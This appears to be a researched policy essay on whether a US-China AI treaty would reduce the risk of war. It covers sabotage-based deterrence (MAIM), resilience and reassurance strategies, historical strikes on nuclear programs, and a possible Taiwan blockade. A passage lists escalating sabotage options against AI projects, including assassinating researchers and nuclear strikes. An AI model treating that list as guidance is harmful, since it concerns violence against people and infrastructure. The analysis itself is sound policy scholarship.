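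A simpler answer is to limit how far AI could suddenly advance if the treaty ended. Davidson leans toward starting with a ban on new data centers and chip factories while software advances slowly, though software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Scher and colleagues would restrict both chips and algorithms. Finke favors raising the cap in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions, which would leave less room for a sudden jump. A fixed expiry date would be riskier, because companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race.

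Whether the risk of collapse makes a treaty worse than no treaty depends on how dangerous the race already was. The Plan A post reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Assuming that every such failure restarts the race, and that a treaty carries no risk of war while it holds, the treaty is worse than racing only if the restarted race is more than twice as likely to end in war as the original one. If the original race had a 10 percent chance of causing a war, the restarted one would need a chance above 20 percent, which is plausible if it lasted two weeks instead of a year. If the original race had a chance above 50 percent, the treaty would be better even if the restarted race were certain to end in war. The argument from stored-up pressure should therefore most worry people who think an attack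 over AI is unlikely without a treaty.

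## The case for keeping the peace without a treaty

The United States and China could try to make the AI race less dangerous without a treaty. Each could make its own AI industry harder to attack, threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, or try to show that it would not use a lead to crush the other. A treaty is worth its risks only if it would keep the peace better than these measures would alone. The evidence for these measures is mostly theoretical, with some comparisons to the Cold War and to attacks on nuclear programs.

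### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which governments deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They agreed with Katzke and Futerman that a race to superintelligence would invite attacks from rivals, but argued that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expected governments to sabotage any such project before it succeeded, because they feared either its owner or that the owner would lose control of the AI. Each government could foresee this, so none would try to build superintelligence.

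Sabotage could take many forms. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists some of them from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centers and the power grid.
5. Small nuclear strikes on AI sites.
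6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics over a wide area.

Delaney took the list partly from the original proposal and added to it, and considers the last steps far less likely than the first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is believable because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. Data centers give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting its data centers, AI companies and chip supply would take a country so much time and effort that it would struggle to stay competitive.

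Under MAIM, a government disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. This is closer to preventive attack than to preemption, the term Hendrycks and Khoja use. It differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a country that launches its weapons expects the other side to destroy it in return.

To keep deterrence by threat of sabotage stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, start with mild steps and escalate gradually, and let each other verify what their data centers are doing. It also recommends that they avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. The paper's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It cites projections that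 getting from there to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

### Whether the threat would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM in March 2025. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

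Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that red lines are less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event while AI progress consists of many small steps. The leading country could therefore "salami slice" its way to superintelligence, never doing enough at once to provoke an attack. It might also spread its training over many sites or hide its data centers. Even if it worked in the open, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI had become. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the inventors of MAIM admit.

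Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably act more boldly if it knew that nobody would shoot.

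This answers the question of red lines well but handles visibility poorly. A government can leave its opponent unsure about what it will punish, but it has to know what the opponent has done. Everyone notices a blackout, but a company could hand its research over to AI with few outward signs.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They are right if governments would resort to sabotage anyway, because it is then better to have rules for it. But if most governments would never have considered sabotage, a doctrine of preparing for it adds a danger. Delaney gives only about a 25 percent chance that Chinese sabotage or the threat of it will slow American AI by six months or more, and so evidently does not think sabotage is inevitable.

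RAND also objects that sabotage may not hurt the victim enough to deter it. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about the most it would lose by ignoring the threat. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a government, giving up is worth nothing, and sabotage works 90 percent of the time. Racing is still worth 1 on average, so the threat deters only if successful sabotage does other damage greater than about 1.1. If sabotage works half the time, the other damage has to be greater than 10.

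Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods if rivals threatened the riskiest ones. If it refused all talks and inspections, everyone would know what it intended. Delaying and exposing a race are real benefits, but the other side would still end up facing a well-protected project and having to decide whether to use much more force.

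The victim might also hit back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A milder response, such as sabotaging Chinese AI in return, might not deter them. Mueller repeats the point, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state that is losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen." If both countries lost their AI industries, the one with the smaller industry would gain on the other. This makes the weaker side's threat more believable, but it also gives that side a reason to attack even when nobody has crossed a red line.

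Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because sabotage stops a project whoever is responsible. But they also describe early, mild sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it has gone too far. Such a warning works only if the rival knows that it was sabotaged and by whom. An American company that lost a training run to an unexplained fault would probably start the run again.

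### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller's own chapter in that collection groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI, whoever might be planning them, into three strategies. It defines AGI as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people and can improve itself.

A country can **protect** its AI so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It might defend data centers against missiles, hide them, reinforce them, or build enough spare capacity that losing a few would not matter. But the country pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever was left unprotected. Protection also deters poorly when an attacker has little to lose. A government might never risk an army on a one-in-20 chance of success, but it could try a cyberattack at those odds repeatedly.

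Without a treaty, a government can still threaten to punish an attacker. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which probably discourage any large strike. These weapons are much less useful against a small or ambiguous attack, because nobody would expect a nuclear response to a damaged cable. Smaller punishments are more believable, but they require the victim to know who was responsible. A government that announces exactly what it will punish also shows its opponent which attacks are safe to make.

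Or it can **reassure** its rival, so that leaving the situation alone looks better than attacking. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel just as desperate. Reassurance could include joint projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about AI development, or deliberately leaving American data centers vulnerable. Mueller warns that rivals pay more attention to actions than to words, and that reputations change slowly. Benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well tend to work better than a single concession.

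These strategies interfere with each other. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it also makes the rival more capable. The forces needed to punish an attack can also carry one out, so acquiring them may frighten the other side.

Deterring an attack on a data center and limiting the deaths from one call for opposite locations. Mueller notes that a government can make its threat to retaliate more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then kill more people and look more likely to escalate. Delaney, by contrast, suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centers in remote places, so that a rival could destroy one without killing many people.

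Making American AI vulnerable on purpose would also be hard. The industry is very large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs to private companies, which would have to agree to the risk. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on both countries' AI staying vulnerable.

Some measures help with one strategy and do little harm to the others. Better ways to trace cyberattacks make punishment more believable without threatening countries that don't plan to attack. Spare capacity in the power grid protects a country without giving it a new weapon. Mueller also advises the leading country not to alarm its rival by exaggerating what AGI could do in war. Following this advice would cost little money but would be difficult in the United States, where AI companies attract investors by promising that their products will transform the world, and have far more influence over public expectations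 than the government does.

### Making a lead less dangerous

Mueller has since developed the protective strategy further. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against the weapons and tactics that a rival's AI might make possible. They intend the strategy to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. They drew inspiration from developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union.

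One advantage of the strategy over both MAIM and a treaty is that the United States can start on it alone, without knowing how advanced China's AI is. If it worked, it would also weaken the motive for preventive war, because a country that could withstand a more advanced rival's attacks would have less to fear from falling behind.

But that benefit goes to whichever country has prepared. American resilience would make Washington less afraid of Chinese AI without reassuring Beijing about American AI. It might even make Beijing more afraid, because mild sabotage would no longer be an option while the American lead continued to grow. The strategy would do most for peace if China adopted it too.

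Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, also centers on resilience but adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible on the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would be constantly ready to strike first.

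Much of this case depends on AI advancing gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and expects many discoveries to take years to test and manufacture. No single moment would then give one country control over the other. Mazarr concedes that leaders might think differently if there were a single profound threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could be such a threshold, because a country only months ahead when it began could be far ahead by the end.

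Resilient Equilibrium has another weakness when both countries adopt it. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, while learning as much as possible about the other side's industry. Each government would then be hiding what the other needed to see. Both would also be trying not to fall behind, which in practice would look a lot like a race.

### Showing restraint

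The strategies so far mostly make an attack harder or more damaging to the attacker. The United States could instead try to convince other governments that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Patell and Guest find that most of the usual ways of doing this fail if other governments are certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage.

Governments often show that they are serious by giving something up immediately, which works if only a sincere government would be willing to do so. Here an aggressive government would be at least as willing, because avoiding an attack now would give it the chance to dominate everyone later. Spending money on gestures of goodwill therefore cannot show whether the United States is peaceful or is waiting until it can dominate.

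A better method is for the United States to hand over something valuable that it would get back only by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest storing many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. However, Congress would probably refuse to hand over enough chips to matter, and a country with a decisive advantage might not miss them, or might take them back by force.

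Washington could also limit what its AI or its weapons can do. Developers might train every American model to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. More speculatively, engineers might build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a guarantee would be the most reassuring, but nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove the training, and other governments would need to be sure there was no secret model without this training.

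More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over decisions to use force. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but it might not have covered an attack using advanced AI, which could be over sooner and involve no soldiers. Some of these steps could also backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States was close to having them.

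Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a realistic case, in which other governments are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 percent, for a combined risk of 10 percent. If American restraint halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse option. If Beijing were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same restraint would still leave a risk of 20 percent.

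Restraint is therefore most useful early, while leaders still have these doubts, and least useful in the emergency it is meant for. China might also find it harder to imitate. Its leaders do not answer to an independent legislature, so a Chinese law on the use of AI weapons would do less to reassure Washington if China were pulling ahead.

### How these measures would fit with a treaty

A treaty can either replace deterrence or rely on it. In the earlier example, a government that gave up its AI program got nothing, so sabotage would deter it only if it did a lot of extra damage. Suppose a treaty guaranteed that the government's rival would stop too, and that this made stopping worth 7. Even if sabotage does no extra damage, racing is worth 1 if sabotage works 90 percent of the time and 5 if it works half the time, so stopping is better in both cases.

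Supporters of MAIM accept much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja write that its simplest forms need no new treaty but that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they describe its tools as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. Wildeford and Delaney suggest a treaty with China as one way to uphold it. In a comment beneath their article, a defender of MAIM raises the possibility of what would in effect be an arms control agreement, with governments keeping their compute in a few large centers even after they no longer had to, so that it stayed vulnerable.

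A treaty would also share one of MAIM's main weaknesses. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, for a moratorium that its members would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Like MAIM, the proposal assumes that governments can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. But MAIM would rely mainly on spies until governments agreed to inspections, and inspectors with a right of access should see more than spies.

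The measures differ a great deal in how well they would combine with a treaty:

| Measure | Effect on a treaty |
|---|---|
| Tracing attacks to their source | Helps, because a government is less likely to blame its treaty partner for an accident or someone else's attack |
| Spare capacity and defenses against AI-enabled weapons | Help, because cheating by the other side would be less dangerous and would leave more time to respond |
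| Storing chips abroad | Helps, because a party that broke the treaty could lose them |
| Leaving data centers vulnerable | Makes a breach easier to stop, but also makes it easier to attack over a false alarm |
| Promising not to attack a rival's AI | Reassures both sides while they comply, but rules out sabotage as a penalty for cheating |
| Threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage | Undermines it, because the threat would protect a cheater as well |
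| Hiding or dispersing data centers | Undermines it, because inspectors could not easily distinguish this from cheating |
| Secretly sabotaging a rival's AI | Undermines it, because discovery would destroy the trust that inspections depend on |

Governments may have to choose among these measures before they know whether they will ever want a treaty. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants the United States to race should favor stronger data centers and training spread over many sites. If Washington took that advice and later decided it wanted a treaty, it would have spent years making its own AI harder to inspect. Research on verification doesn't have this drawback, and Delaney recommends it both to people who want the United States to race and to those who would rather have MAIM hold it back.

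## How likely is an attack over AI?

How much a treaty could reduce the risk of war depends on how likely an attack would be without one. The most direct study of the question is a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They consider how continued rapid progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect international politics, leaving aside whether anyone can build it. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

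### What would make an attack attractive

A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses a framework of four variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them:

1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
2. How well different preventive actions would work.
3. How much those actions would cost.
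4. How inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, whether that means a war or excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger.

An attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the United States and China to reach each milestone so close together that neither can reshape the world before the other catches up. They add that a country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. The current gap of about three months fits their view, though a gap that short could matter much more if AI systems begin to improve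 themselves rapidly.

Whether a government attacks also depends on what it expects the attack to achieve. Even a successful strike on data centers would mostly just delay a rival's AI development, because the researchers would keep their knowledge and copies of the models would probably survive elsewhere. A year's delay might still matter a lot to a government that was only a year behind. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and reinforcing data centers so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

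The risk to the attacker depends mostly on the method, and is far lower for an untraceable cyberattack than for a missile strike. But Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, so an attacker may have to accept more risk to do more damage.

In Patell and Guest's example, Beijing sees a 10 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it against China. A missile strike that halved that chance would make sense only if it had less than about a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, assuming that Beijing considers the two outcomes equally bad. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the chance of its being used against China would be 40 percent, and Beijing might accept up to a 20 percent chance of nuclear war to halve it. A cyberattack might reduce the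 danger only from 10 percent to 9, but it would be worth making if it had less than a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war.

By this reasoning, quiet sabotage is much easier to justify than a missile strike, which is hard to justify unless leaders are very sure what AI will do.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In that case the attacker already has AGI and its target is about to catch up, whereas in the usual scenario China attacks an American project that is about to succeed. One likely reason is that the owner knows what AGI can do, while a country that has never seen it has to rely on a forecast. The owner may also have better means of attack. In terms of the commitment problem, a country with a monopoly is in decline, because its relative position will worsen once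 a rival catches up.

The United States was in this position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Some Americans argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman did not start one. That is mildly reassuring, although the United States had few bombs for much of that time and the Soviet army could have overrun a large part of Europe in response.

If a monopoly on AGI is the greater danger, a treaty would do the most good if it stopped development before anyone had AGI. After that, negotiators would have to persuade the country that has it to share it, give it up or let its rival catch up.

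### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, and as long as that remains true, neither can safely dominate the other. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to change this. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

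A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, all at about the same time. AGI might be excellent at analyzing the sensor data, but the attack would still depend on thousands of pieces of hardware working as intended, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps to all succeed, and each had a 99.9 percent chance, the attack would have a 37 percent chance of success. This example overstates the difficulty because a real attack would have some backups, but the defender can make the attack harder with cheap decoys.

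A country could also try to disarm its opponent with a cyberattack. Fearon expects that disabling the systems that control nuclear weapons would work only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could prepare by isolating those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes. A colleague of Fearon's suggested Lake Superior for the United States and Lake Qinghai for China.

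A perfect missile defense seems even harder to Fearon. Missiles can change course at random, and a computer cannot predict a random choice from the information it has. Decoys would multiply the number of objects to track. A country that faced a perfect missile shield could also deliver its bombs another way, such as by smuggling small ones into the other country before a war. Fearon points out that drug smugglers get large quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them.

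Wealth would not make much difference either. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population, 2 percent of China's, and a much smaller economy than either, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its rival is much richer. AGI could therefore make the United States many times richer than China without giving it a safe way to conquer China.

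This is a good argument against a deliberate war to prevent AGI, because if it is right, most of what such a war is supposed to prevent would not happen anyway. But it relies on the defender having time to respond. Fearon expects delays between an AGI's ideas and working weapons, since someone has to build factories and train soldiers, but he accepts that the speed of each side's response could matter. He also makes an exception for an AGI that could control people's minds, though he doubts that one could.

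Fearon's argument also leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting a treaty, which is the risk that AI systems will threaten security by pursuing goals of their own. He says he has no considered view on this. Nuclear weapons might deter Washington from using AGI against Beijing, but they would not help Beijing if Washington lost control of the AGI. So a Chinese leader who accepted everything Fearon says about deterrence could still want to stop an American project.

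### What leaders might believe

Mueller replies that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. He divides the path to war into two steps. AI first has to make leaders more interested in using force, and then deterrence has to fail. He thinks people who write about AI and war pay too little attention to the second step. Governments have always had many reasons to dislike each other, but wars between them have been rare, especially in the last 80 years. He sees no obvious reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. But he also attributes many major wars to bad decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information.

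In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon," as The Washington Times (2025) reported. His example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate by cyber means. Such a victim might still be able to launch nuclear missiles, but a worried senator might overlook that.

RAND has also tried to find out how such beliefs would affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond after someone had developed AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This supports Mueller's point that beliefs matter, but it is weaker evidence that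 officials would order an attack, since an aggressive response could take many forms and the participants did not have to live with the consequences. The need to bypass procedures is perhaps more worrying, because they exist partly to catch mistakes.

Clark thinks that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them uninformed would also be reckless. Supporters of a treaty face the same dilemma.

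Delaney expects Beijing to follow American AI closely and to learn a lot through espionage, so its beliefs about American progress should roughly match the facts. But he notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. While that doubt lasts, Beijing has little reason to attack over AI. If the doubters are wrong, they could change their minds suddenly, with little time left to consider milder responses.

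China might also be content to let the United States get to AGI first. Mueller suggests that Beijing could plan to copy American advances and put them to better use. An attack would then destroy the research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI that a private company had built.

False beliefs could be most dangerous in a crisis that has already begun. Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right about first strikes, but they think even unjustified fear of one could make governments quick to shoot. They add that both sides might enter a war expecting to win, one of them unaware that it had suffered a secret cyberattack. Fearon is more hopeful about the effects of cyber intrusion, because if neither military can trust its own computers, both should hesitate to start anything complicated. However, this works only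 if leaders suspect an intrusion, and in the case Rendall and colleagues describe, the victim has not noticed it.

### What formal models add

Game theory can show what two governments would do if they had certain goals and choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and spend less effort on reducing risks. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI and receives a larger payoff than the other. Acceleration makes the resulting AGI more dangerous.

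A simplified example shows why both countries might accelerate even though this leaves both worse off. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2. If both go at the normal pace, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. If only one accelerates, suppose its chance of winning rises to 75 percent, but the extra risk it bears lowers its expected value by 1. It then expects 7, and the other expects 4. If both accelerate, each has an even chance again but bears the extra risk, so each expects 5, less than if neither had accelerated. Even so, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does.

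In the full model, countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they perceive. When the risks seem greater, both may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. This supports the idea that a shared understanding of the dangers would help a treaty last. The model is poor evidence about war, because countries in it choose only between two speeds of development, and the loser cannot attack.

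In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a United States and China that can hurt each other. In the first version of the model, both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated interactions and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

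Two rivals that expect to keep dealing with each other can often cooperate, since each can punish the other later for cheating. This may not hold for AI, because a decisive breakthrough would leave the loser with no later opportunity to punish the winner.

Root's model gives more hopeful results when it includes risks that build up over time for both countries, such as the misuse of AI, its spread to others or a loss of control. These risks could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate to stop others from getting AGI. That is encouraging for a treaty, but they might find such cooperation easier to accept than limits on themselves.

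Root shows that sabotage can be rational for both sides, given certain payoffs. The finding can't show how likely sabotage is, because nobody knows whether real leaders see the payoffs that way. It also depends on what counts as sabotage. American restrictions on chip exports already slow China's AI development, and few people would call them an act of war.

### Past attacks on nuclear programs

Governments have faced a similar decision when a rival was trying to build its first nuclear weapons, and sometimes they attacked. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, to Israel and the United States. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

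In other cases, governments considered an attack and held back. American officials discussed action against China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964. Soviet officials raised the idea of striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few weapons. In 1994, the Clinton administration studied a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate.

Whether governments attacked seems to have depended mainly on how the target could retaliate. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their sites were attacked. North Korea probably had none in 1994 either, but its artillery could reach Seoul. A war between the United States and China would be far more dangerous than a war with any of these countries, so the cases in which governments held back are probably the better guide to an open strike over AI. Stuxnet is a better guide to sabotage, since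 it did physical damage without starting a war.

This record is an imperfect guide to AI. China's first bomb could not have given it dominance over the United States, whereas some people expect AGI to give a country such dominance. A leader who shared that belief would have a stronger motive to attack than any American or Soviet leader had in the 1960s. But an attack today would be less likely to stop the rival's program, because American AI companies have many data centers, while a nuclear program usually depends on a few reactors and enrichment plants.

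### Data centers as military targets

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli military campaign against Iran (Balents 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now*). Balents calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of targets that included dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

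Iran's strikes show that a much weaker country can hit expensive computing sites with drones, and may choose to. They are weak evidence of whether anyone would start a war over AI. Iran was already at war, and its aim was to retaliate, not to stop the United States from building AGI. It also hit buildings in the Gulf, which is less escalatory than hitting buildings in Virginia or Texas.

Some of the discussion in Washington has turned to American strikes on China. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), about how AGI could change the balance of power between the two countries. At an online event, he said that the United States should prepare for situations in which it might have to take extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, which could include espionage and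 military strikes on Chinese data centers. He wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

Militaries prepare for many wars they never fight, so planning for a strike doesn't mean intending one. Deciding in advance what evidence a president should demand might prevent an attack based on a rumor. But Chinese officials can hear this discussion too, and they may conclude that their data centers need more protection or that China should be ready to strike first. If the United States develops AGI first, their concern would fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that the country with AGI may be the more likely attacker.

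AI sites could also become targets in a war that began for other reasons. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Mueller writes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. Fearon adds that better AI could make such a war more tempting, because it might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. Nuclear weapons would still protect China and the United States from conquest, but they protect Taiwan less reliably.

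## Would a treaty deter a blockade of Taiwan?

China could stop chip exports from Taiwan and so slow American AI without attacking the United States. A blockade, which uses ships, aircraft or inspections to cut a territory's trade, would disrupt the chip supply, the part of the AI industry that American companies would find hardest to replace. No government has tried a blockade for this purpose, so the evidence consists of scenarios, Chinese military exercises, figures on chip production, and arguments about what Beijing wants.

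### Why a blockade is the likeliest use of force

The other ways to slow American AI by force have drawbacks for Beijing. Missiles fired at data centers in Virginia or Texas would risk nuclear retaliation. Hacking is safer, and China would probably try it first, but companies can usually repair the damage and start again. An invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips but start an enormous war. The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, expects a blockade to kill fewer people than an invasion and finds it "hard to imagine American troops coming to Taiwan's aid" in a blockade.

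*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a hypothetical blockade in 2027. China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. It demands that aircraft bound for the island land at Chinese airports first and that ships stop for inspection off the Chinese coast. Insurers warn shipping companies away, and most air cargo stops. Beijing then offers to protect all traffic if the chipmaker TSMC sells it a controlling stake.

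Collins and Erickson consider a blockade unlikely, but they explain why it might tempt Beijing. China could raise or lower the pressure, using anything from militia boats to warships. If the interruptions were informal and intermittent, Washington would struggle to decide how to respond. The United States would also have to fire the first shot.

In the scenario, Beijing promises to keep chip shipments moving because it wants to own TSMC. A government that wanted to slow American AI could use the same inspections to hold back AI chips while letting phone chips through.

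China has practiced much of this. A 2026 Domino Theory essay on AI and Taiwan counts seven major exercises encircling the island since August 2022. In one of the two held in 2025, Chinese forces rehearsed boarding and inspecting ships, and in the other they rehearsed keeping foreign forces out. The exercises are good evidence that China wants to be able to impose a blockade. But American arms sales and Taiwanese politics explain them well enough, so they don't do much to show that China would impose one over AI.

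A blockade aimed at American AI might also be more dangerous than The Cipher Brief's judgment suggests, because the more it harmed American AI, the more reason Washington would have to break it by force.

### A closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the fullest case that the AI race could bring on an attack. The "silicon shield" is the idea that China will leave Taiwan alone because a war would cut off chips that everyone, including China, needs. American export controls have weakened the shield by stopping China from buying the best of those chips. China now has less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories stop, while the American lead in AI depends on them.

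*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, warns that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's advantage in chips and let China gain a decisive advantage in AI.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that time is running out for such a move. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but they think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. After that, cutting off the island would do less damage to American AI. If Chinese leaders believed they were falling irrevocably behind, they would have a reason to act early, as a declining state does in the commitment problem.

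Several political dates also fall close together in 2027 and 2028. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress late that year may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most to Beijing, because the party has staked its legitimacy on unification. They also list reasons for Xi to wait: a fragile economy, corruption scandals in an army with little combat experience, and perhaps a belief that Americans are overexcited about AGI.

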